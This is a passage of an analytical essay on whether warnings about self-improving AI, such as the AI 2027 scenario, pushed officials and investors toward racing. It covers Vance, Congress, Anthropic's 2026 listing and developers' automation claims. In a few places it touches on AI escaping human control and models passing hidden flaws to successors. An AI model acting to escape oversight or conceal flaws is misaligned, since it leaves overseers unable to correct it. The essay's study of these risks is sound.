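Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated the charge that they were encouraging what they described. They wrote in the introduction that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation", and in a box before the two endings that they preferred the slowdown ending but didn't endorse many of the choices in it. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that people sometimes mix predictions with recommendations in the hope of making the predictions come true. "We emphatically are not doing this," they wrote, explaining that they hoped the events would never happen. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland was later disappointed by how little good work appeared.

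There is no reason to doubt that the AI 2027 authors oppose a race, but a prediction can change behaviour whatever its author wants. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, a country races because it expects its rival to race. An American official who finds the story's account of China convincing has a reason to hurry, even if he accepts that the authors don't want him to. But the story could also reassure him, because its Chinese leaders ask for arms control several times and its American leaders refuse.

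AI 2027 also includes a warning that backfires. According to a note, safety researchers had for years called automated AI research the most dangerous thing to watch for, mainly because a company might use it internally and leave everyone else behind. In the story, OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason to tell the public nothing. Later, the leaked memo leads to government oversight, as its writers hoped, and two changed votes then make the difference between survival and extinction. AI 2027 evidently treats a warning as something that could matter a great deal, though nobody could be sure whether it would help or backfire.

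### Vance's answer to Ross Douthat

Vance had a clear position on AI before the scenario came out. At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he compared AI to the steam engine and said excessive regulation could kill the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. He told the audience he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

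*New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published his interview with Kokotajlo on 15 May as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later he published an interview with Vance, recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Douthat and Vance mainly discussed religion, immigration and trade, according to the summary in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), but also AI.

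Vance was optimistic about jobs, saying that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work and that AI might let truck drivers get more sleep. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* objected that the number of bank tellers had halved since 2007, and that self-driving trucks are valuable because they don't need drivers. Vance was more worried about teenagers confiding in chatbots. He volunteered that he worried about the larger dangers too, and that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, though he hadn't listened to the podcast.

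Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He also said that the government wasn't equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, but the Church was.

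Some critics concluded that the scenario had failed. It may have been meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, but the vice president it reached thought of pausing mainly as a way of losing to China. One critic argued on a web forum that politicians who have to choose between a pause and beating China will always reject the pause, so presenting the choice that way could turn them against regulation altogether.

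Others thought the interview was an extraordinary success for a single piece of writing. They argued that American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for about a decade, so AI 2027 hadn't given Vance that idea. Given that history, they found it remarkable that he didn't immediately dismiss a pause, and they thought his question about China was reasonable.

The defenders are right about the cause, since Vance gave his Paris speech two months before AI 2027 was published. Aschenbrenner and the commission on China had also already made the argument about losing to China. But the defenders give Vance slightly too much credit, because Douthat brought up the idea of a pause. Vance then admitted that he didn't know whether the government could carry one out.

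His objection was also conditional. He asked whether China would stop, and an agreement that each side could verify might settle that question. He didn't say that the United States should race even if China stopped, as somebody in a prisoner's dilemma would. His condition is weak evidence that he was open to a deal, since politicians often attach conditions to things they don't intend to do.

Vance is not known to have acted differently after the interview either. The day after it appeared, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. The administration kept looking for ways to override state laws, and in December President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge them. On this evidence, the scenario reached one of the most powerful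 people in the country and slightly changed how he talked about AI. Even that may overstate its effect, because Vance would naturally say different things in a speech against European regulation than in a conversation with a fellow Catholic in Rome.

### Congress, Europe and China

Officials can want the United States to lead in AI and also worry about losing control of it. On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". At the hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of it. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, raised the prospect of AI systems doing their own research and development. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the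 committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to require this.

In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including for loss of control. Hawley is also a strong critic of China. Such politicians show that officials who hear about AI's power don't always ignore its danger. It is hard to tell where they got their concerns, because by mid-2025 members of Congress could have heard about self-improving AI from lobbyists, company executives, constituents or the news.

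On 9 August, David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because the leading model had not improved itself and left the others behind, and several companies had models of similar ability. GPT-5 had been released two days earlier, and many users had found it disappointing. His reasoning was premature, since AI 2027 had been published only four months before and its rapid acceleration doesn't start until 2027. But it matters for the claim that warnings backfire, because someone who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy won't be persuaded by a warning to start a crash programme to build it.

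European officials were discussing fast AI progress without relying on AI 2027. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said on 20 May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the next year, although the Commission had once expected this around 2050. When researchers asked for her evidence, the Commission pointed to public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Altman and Amodei. This is good support for the redundancy argument, that an outside warning adds little once developers publicly promise the same thing.

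European work on the risks of automated AI research also predated *AI 2027*. The first draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published five months earlier in November 2024, listed such automation among the risks that companies should assess, because it could make progress faster and less predictable. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code and later recommended *AI 2027* on the scenario's website. In Britain, more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI by the end of 2025. The campaign began before *AI 2027* was published but may have benefited from the attention the scenario attracted.

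Chinese policy in 2025 looked little like the scenario in AI 2027, in which Communist Party hawks persuade their leader in mid-2026 to merge the country's AI companies into one project. In July the government published a plan for international cooperation on AI and proposed a new world organisation for it. In August the State Council set out to spread existing AI widely, with a target for AI agents and devices to reach 70% of the key areas of the economy and society by 2027. These published plans don't rule out a secret project, but China did not respond to a year of American talk about superintelligence by publicly racing to build it.

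### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, but the plan's aim was set before *AI 2027* appeared. Trump had ordered the plan in January, with a deadline of 180 days and the stated aim of keeping American AI dominant, and the public had until 15 March to send comments. The title therefore doesn't by itself show that officials had absorbed a warning about a race.

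The plan mentions neither recursive self-improvement nor the scenario. Most of it is about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI to allies. A few of its proposals would fit the concerns of Kokotajlo and his co-authors, including research on how to understand and control AI systems, government tests of the most advanced models for national security threats, and better protection of AI companies against spies and insiders. Researchers had been asking for all of these for years.

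Dean Ball, the main staff author of the administration's plan, knew the argument about automated AI research well, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. In October 2024, he and Kokotajlo had written an article in *Time* proposing that companies tell the public about dangerous new capabilities, publish the goals and rules they give their models, explain why they think the models are safe, and protect employees who report problems. The two disagreed about much else. The plan included neither a crash programme to start an intelligence explosion nor the transparency rules meant to make one safer.

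The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, comes closer to a government project for automated research. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

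But automating science is different from automating AI research. The order's examples are fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, materials and semiconductors, and it doesn't mention AI that builds better AI. Better chips would help AI companies, so the mission could indirectly help AI speed up its own development. The goal of a doubling in ten years is also very modest compared with *AI 2027*, in which research speeds up fiftyfold in two. If officials had believed *AI 2027* and wanted to act it out, they would probably have given money and computers to the leading AI company, as the president does in the scenario.

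### Experiments and exercises with officials

Randomised experiments could separate the effect of a warning from what officials already believed. One of the closest is a 2023 study by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Each legislator received, at random, a story about AI, expert information, or a plain message about the organisation. The messages presented AI either as an ethical problem or as a matter of economic and technological competition. The researchers recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information, and with both more than with the plain message.

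This finding supports the decision to write a scenario, since legislators apparently don't need a technical report to take an interest. But the study measured interest rather than policy, and its messages weren't about an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't show whether a story about a race would make legislators want to race.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested warnings about extinction more directly, but on the public. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which is evidence against the complaint that such warnings are a distraction. But the experiments provide little evidence about how the warnings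 affect people with the power to start a national AI project.

A decisive experiment on senior officials would be hard to run because there are so few of them. If reading a warning raised support for a negotiated pause from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 770 officials, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Congress has only 535 members. An experiment on legislative staff or military officers would be more practical, though they might respond differently from the people they work for.

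Tabletop exercises can reach more senior people, but they usually lack a comparison group. Before publishing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 of them, with participants playing roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese leadership and the AI systems themselves. The team used the exercises, along with comments from more than 100 people, to help decide what each side might plausibly do. It didn't design them to measure whether players left more cautious or more competitive.

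A similar game, Intelligence Rising, has a longer published record. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 sessions, some of them with people from government and industry. Players often fell into destabilising races. They also often negotiated international agreements, but these proved fragile. These are the organisers' own observations of a game they designed to teach people about AI risks, so they can't show what officials would do in office. The organisers of either game could learn much more by asking players about a pause and a national AI project before the session, right after it, and six months later.

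### A text that recommended racing and one that didn't

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* come close to a natural experiment. Both were long, widely read forecasts with similar timelines, but only Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, told the United States to race. If such advice were what makes governments race, his essays should have led to more racing than *AI 2027* did.

There is a hint of this, since the commission on China called for its Manhattan Project after the essays, whereas Vance, the most prominent official reader of *AI 2027*, said he was worried. But little evidence links the commission to the essays, and Vance was answering an interviewer who asked about the danger. The scenario also came out under a different president and after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed American investors in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Any of these differences could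 explain the responses, and two texts are far too few for the differences to average out.

The government did much the same after both texts. It supported more data centres, fewer rules and a lead over China, but did not set up a project to build superintelligence. Most likely, readers took from each text what fitted the policy they already had. That counts against the idea that *AI 2027* started a race, but it also gives less reason to hope that a frightening enough story would stop one.

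AI 2027 may have encouraged caution more outside government than within it. Lifland put its reception at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He has no count of the people who entered AI safety because of it, but he thinks they have a clearer idea of the danger than those who came by other routes.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group made the recommendation that AI 2027 had left out. It called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly and openly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan addresses Vance's question about China. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report the argument that each side could check on the other, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring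 equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. The group puts the chance that governments will adopt the plan, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%.

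## 2023 to 2026: self-improving AI as an investment case

Investors can act on a belief in an intelligence explosion faster than governments can, because they can buy shares the same day, while a government has to persuade a legislature before it can spend much. From 2023, some AI companies and at least one investment fund told investors that AI would speed up its own development and that the leaders would be hard to catch. The companies and the fund accepted the premise of the warnings but drew a different conclusion. Ord had listed a leader's growing advantage among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, but the same advantage gives investors a reason to buy shares in the leader early.

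### Why a growing lead is worth paying for

Ord's simple model of the loop shows what the investor hopes for. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind, and the leader's first doubling of capability takes twelve months. The equation then gives these ratios between the leader's capability and its rival's:

| | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
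| r = 0.5 (progress fades) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| r = 1 (progress is steady) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| r = 1.5 (progress grows) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

In the bottom row, the rival is still only six months behind after three years, but the leader now completes more than two doublings in that time. If most customers want the best model, the leader also earns most of the revenue and can spend it on more computing power.

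The risk of human extinction does little to deter investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, jokes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company might kill everyone, but that its shares and bonds would then perform identically. Suppose a $100 share has a 70% chance of falling to $50, a 20% chance of rising to $500 and a 10% chance of ending in human extinction. If humanity survives, the share is worth $150 on average. If the chance of extinction doubles and the other two outcomes keep their proportions, that figure is still $150, and no other investment would pay out after extinction either. A buyer who cares about humanity may still refuse, but he knows that his few shares barely change the risk. A law that halts AI training, by contrast, hurts AI shares and leaves other shares alone, so investors have more financial reason to fear such a law than to fear extinction.

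The investment case has weak points. The table assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but AI companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. Competition could also lower prices, so that the gains go to customers. And if Aschenbrenner was right that the government will take charge of the project, shareholders may not keep the profits.

### Anthropic's pitch of 2023

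In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a presentation Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion within eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A month earlier, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic had publicly warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make progress dangerously fast.

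The presentation also mentioned a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which TechCrunch connected with constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. This method changes how a model behaves but doesn't require it to do research on its successor. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) therefore reads too much into the phrase when it cites it as evidence that the company was building towards recursive self-improvement all along. The sentence about rivals never catching up is better evidence that Anthropic was pitching investors on a permanent lead, though that lead could have come from money and data as well as from recursive self-improvement.

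The forecast that nobody would be able to catch the leader looks wrong so far, because the lead seems to have changed hands within months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's models were impressive, and then had the best model again with Claude Opus 5.5.

In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google promised up to $2 billion the next month. Both companies rent out computing power, and Anthropic was going to need a great deal of it, so they could have made the same investments without believing that AI would speed up its own development.

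### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner made money from his forecast most directly, through a fund he named Situational Awareness LP after the essays. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe. Its research director was Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year.

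The fund's filings with the American regulator listed about $250 million of holdings at the end of 2024 and about $5.5 billion a year later. These figures overstate the money involved, because the regulator counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers. Aschenbrenner mostly bet on companies that supply the AI boom, including the chipmaker Intel, the data-centre company CoreWeave and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity. This fits his essays, in which electricity and chips limit the American effort.

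Few other cases link a text about an intelligence explosion to an investment so clearly, but the investment probably had little effect on AI development. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to whoever sold them. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital.

### Two start-ups named after the loop

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. At Google they had led the development of AlphaChip, which uses machine learning to arrange the parts of a computer chip. They argue that AI can design better chips much faster than engineers can, and that those chips will then train better AI. The company raised $35 million in December 2025 and another $300 million the next month, at a valuation of $4 billion. A factory still needs months to make a new chip, which slows this cycle.

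Recursive Superintelligence aims to build AI that proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to improve itself. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, started the company with researchers from several leading laboratories. In May 2026 it announced that it had raised $650 million from investors including Google's venture capital arm and Nvidia, at a valuation of $4.65 billion.

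Neither company had much of a product to show, so investors were paying for the argument that AI could improve itself and for the founders' records. That makes the two companies good candidates for an attention hazard. But the founders didn't need a warning to learn that AI might improve AI, because they had been working on parts of the self-improvement loop for years. AlphaChip dates from 2020, and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Socher's co-founders, helped publish a system in 2023 that rewrites its own prompts to get better results. A warning could have made the investors more willing to pay, but there is no documentary evidence that one did.

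### What Anthropic told the stock market

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. In these documents, the company presents the self-improvement loop to investors as both a strength and a danger.

Anthropic presents Claude's role in its own development as a business strength. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Since April, the company's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had exceeded its staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic describes a feedback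 loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position".

Investors should read the 45-fold figure with care, because code is only one input to AI research and a model can write a lot of it without producing many discoveries. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as before. That is a large change, but much smaller than a 45-fold one.

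In the section on risks, Anthropic describes the same loop as a source of danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports two of the company's warnings, that a model could pass its flaws to its successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate" and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to test them. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic says it has already used AI in developing models whose jump in ability its staff recognised only after the work was finished. The company also warned that it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI, though it had not judged any existing model to be past that point. It promised to keep people involved in developing its models even if full automation became possible.

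Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, because the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The argument for investing therefore also gives the company a reason to hurry. If rivals' self-improvement loops are also speeding up, Anthropic must keep advancing to stay in the business it has described to its shareholders.

Anthropic went ahead with the sale. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier, and it sold about 980 million shares rather than the planned 825 million. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Trading began on 19 November,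 and the shares closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Within a week they had dipped below their listing-day price, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

### The statement against Anthropic

On the day Anthropic set its price, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further and said that the company's leaders "wear two faces". He wrote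 that they warn of extinction in public but boast to investors in private that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

The signatories disagree about AI. Nate Soares of MIRI wants to stop superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement to build it faster. Constantin (2026) names Verdon in *‘Not a safe AI company’* alongside Nobel and Turing prize winners. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI who now runs another AI company, also signed. People who think the danger is real and Anthropic is reckless can sign the same three sentences as people who think the danger is imaginary and Anthropic is deceitful.

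Tegmark's contrast between public and private is out of date. The 2023 presentation was private, but Anthropic published its 2026 claims about acceleration in the same document as its warning, so any contradiction between them is public. The rest of the charge, that the company is helping to create the danger it describes, is true. Anthropic's usual defence is that careful developers should be in front, but this justifies the work only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and would slow down when necessary. The critics have a good point here, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short.

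Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and no direct reply seems to have followed. The closest thing to a reply is a message Amodei published when trading opened, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to pace the training and release of new systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to give in to business pressure. A week later he wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't say where the limit should be.

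### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think the developers' warnings are a form of marketing, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats the industry's boasts and turns them into fears. Inc. Russia suggests that the alarming passages in Anthropic's filing may partly be marketing, though it accepts that Claude's abilities leapt in 2026. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks instead accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its competitors.

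If a company wrote its warnings for investors, it would presumably describe AI's power in detail and its danger vaguely. It would present itself as the safe choice and ask for nothing that might reduce its revenue. It would also tend to issue the warnings when it was raising money.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* looks suspicious by that last test. It came out in the same week of June as the confidential draft. It reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025, and that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Both claims would appeal to investors. But Anthropic also asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. An investor who expected that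 slowdown would pay less for the shares. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making the request until its rivals agree.

The prospectus is a better test, since its main readers are investors. If talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have put it at the front. Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as it can. Its staff are much blunter outside the filing. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote in 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. So the company seems to have said more about extinction when it wasn't selling anything. It did advertise the acceleration to investors. The 93 pages of risks aren't much evidence either way. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and listing a risk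 gives them some protection against later lawsuits.

Another way to test sincerity is to look at what people risked or gave up to warn others. Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, neither of whom was selling AI, are two examples. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

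Amodei has faced milder consequences. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes how Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly rebuked him after he called for limits on chip exports to China. Nvidia later invested in Anthropic anyway, and export limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The marketing theory therefore explains the acceleration figures fairly well but the talk of extinction poorly. As with Altman in 2015, though, knowing a company's motives does little to settle whether its warnings encourage investment, because an investor learns as much about AI's power from a cynical warning as from a sincere one. In September 2026, five weeks before its prospectus, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research on new models. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, the company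 said it wanted to narrow the gap between what laboratories know and what the public knows, and it may well have meant it.

### How much of the money followed a warning

The next table sets the money that most plausibly followed warnings or forecasts of self-improvement beside the rest of Anthropic's funding.

| Money | Amount | What investors had to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | about $0.7 billion | No product on sale; several large backers feared AI |
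| Safe Superintelligence, 2024–25 | about $3 billion | No product; Ilya Sutskever's record and his promise to build superintelligence safely |
| Ricursive and Recursive, 2025–26 | about $1 billion | The self-improvement argument and the founders' records |
| Situational Awareness LP, August 2025 | over $1.5 billion | Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| Anthropic, 2023 to June 2026 | about $140 billion | A product on sale and fast-growing revenue |
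| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | about $107 billion | $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months |

The first four rows add up to about $6 billion, or roughly 2% of the total. Investors would have put in some of that even without the warnings, since Sutskever could have raised money on his reputation alone. The table leaves out the other large developers, but most of their money also came after they had products to sell, so adding them would probably lower the share.

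Revenue explains the large sums much better. Big Technology reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and that most of it came from businesses paying to use its models. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times the figure for the same period in 2025. One investor told Moran that the market was losing interest in computing "at any cost" and would now judge companies by results. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, had wanted the prospectus to explain who would control the company and how it would spread its business among several suppliers after 2029, which are questions analysts ask about any fast-growing company.

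A buyer could pay $83 a share for Anthropic because of its revenue growth, without believing in an intelligence explosion or even thinking about recursive self-improvement. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. This is very expensive for an ordinary company, but Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47% in three months, and two more quarters like that would bring the ratio down to about 10. Many buyers must still have thought about it to some extent, since the company told them that self-improvement was behind the growth, and nobody can say how much lower the valuation would have been if they hadn't.

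The small early investments may have mattered more than their size suggests. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round because he feared AI, and $500 million of its second came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism and gave money to work on AI risk. Few ordinary investors would have put half a billion dollars into a laboratory with nothing to sell in early 2022, though many would have after ChatGPT came out that November, given that Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. Without backers who feared AI, the company would probably have started smaller and reached its present position perhaps a year later.

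The later investment may do more to limit restraint than any warning did to attract investors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't order them to go faster. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep Amodei's promise for a year or so. After a much longer pause, it would have bills it could pay only by growing rapidly.

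## October 2025 to November 2026: developers announce the goal themselves

AI companies had already made clear that they wanted to automate AI research when Anthropic described its self-improvement loop to stock-market investors. A year earlier, Sam Altman had announced two dates for it in a public livestream, and OpenAI's main competitors had made vaguer statements of the same kind. The redundancy argument, that an outside warning adds little once developers have announced the same goal, is based on these statements.

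### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he called these aims the "core thrust" of the company's research.

Other developers had been less specific. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test better algorithms. It sped up one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, but he gave no measurements. In August Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement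 loop", because one model could help generate training data for the next. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, described several such statements that summer. It also quoted Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that wants to automate software engineering, who thought AI was still very far from doing even fairly simple programming tasks by itself.

OpenAI was interested in building an automated researcher before *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* came out. In July 2023 it announced a four-year plan to build one of roughly human ability that would work on AI safety, and Aschenbrenner later worked on the team responsible. Either publication could still in principle have influenced Altman, since *Situational Awareness* came out sixteen months before his livestream and *AI 2027* six months before it.

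OpenAI's 2023 plan complicates both sides of the argument. It predates the forecasts of 2024 and 2025, so they didn't give OpenAI the idea, but the people behind it had taken older warnings seriously. They expected superintelligence, doubted that humans could learn to control it in time without help, and concluded that AI should do much of that research. OpenAI still gives safety research as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. An AI that can do safety research can probably do much other AI research too.

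### What the companies measured in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which gave figures for Claude's part in its own development. On 6 September OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had met its first target. Later that month Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude leads.

| What the company measured | Result | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
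| Code that Anthropic's engineers ship | Eight times as much per quarter as in 2021–2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Whether OpenAI has a "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Yes, by September | OpenAI |
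| Work by OpenAI's agents for every eight hours of human work | 3.1 agent workdays, up from less than one in June | OpenAI |

None of these numbers measures how fast AI is improving, and an agent's workday may produce little of value. OpenAI set its own target, defined what would count as meeting it and judged that it had succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures.

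By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. This spending is harder to dismiss than a public statement, because a company wouldn't give up that much computing power it could sell just for publicity.

Both companies published warnings alongside these figures. OpenAI wrote that it didn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it wanted the law to require AI companies to disclose their progress towards it. Anthropic's June post, which called for preparing for a slowdown, is also both an announcement and a warning. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as saying the post contains "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

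### How far the redundancy argument goes

The argument is convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has announced it will automate AI research by March 2028 doesn't need to get the idea from a book or a forum essay. It also has better information than any outside writer, because it can watch its own agents at work.

But the argument applies only to warnings that came after the developers had made up their minds. Bostrom's book influenced the people who founded OpenAI in 2015, ten years before OpenAI announced the goal. If the early warnings helped to create the companies now making these announcements, the announcements don't show that those warnings were harmless.

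Other readers, such as foreign-policy specialists, small companies and foreign governments, may not have known what the developers knew, because they don't see OpenAI's internal data and many of them don't watch its livestreams. Still, when they did hear about automated AI research, it was often from a developer. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, called Anthropic's June post arguably the most important development in a month of public conflict between the company and the government. The European Commission had likewise relied on AI executives for its forecast in 2025.

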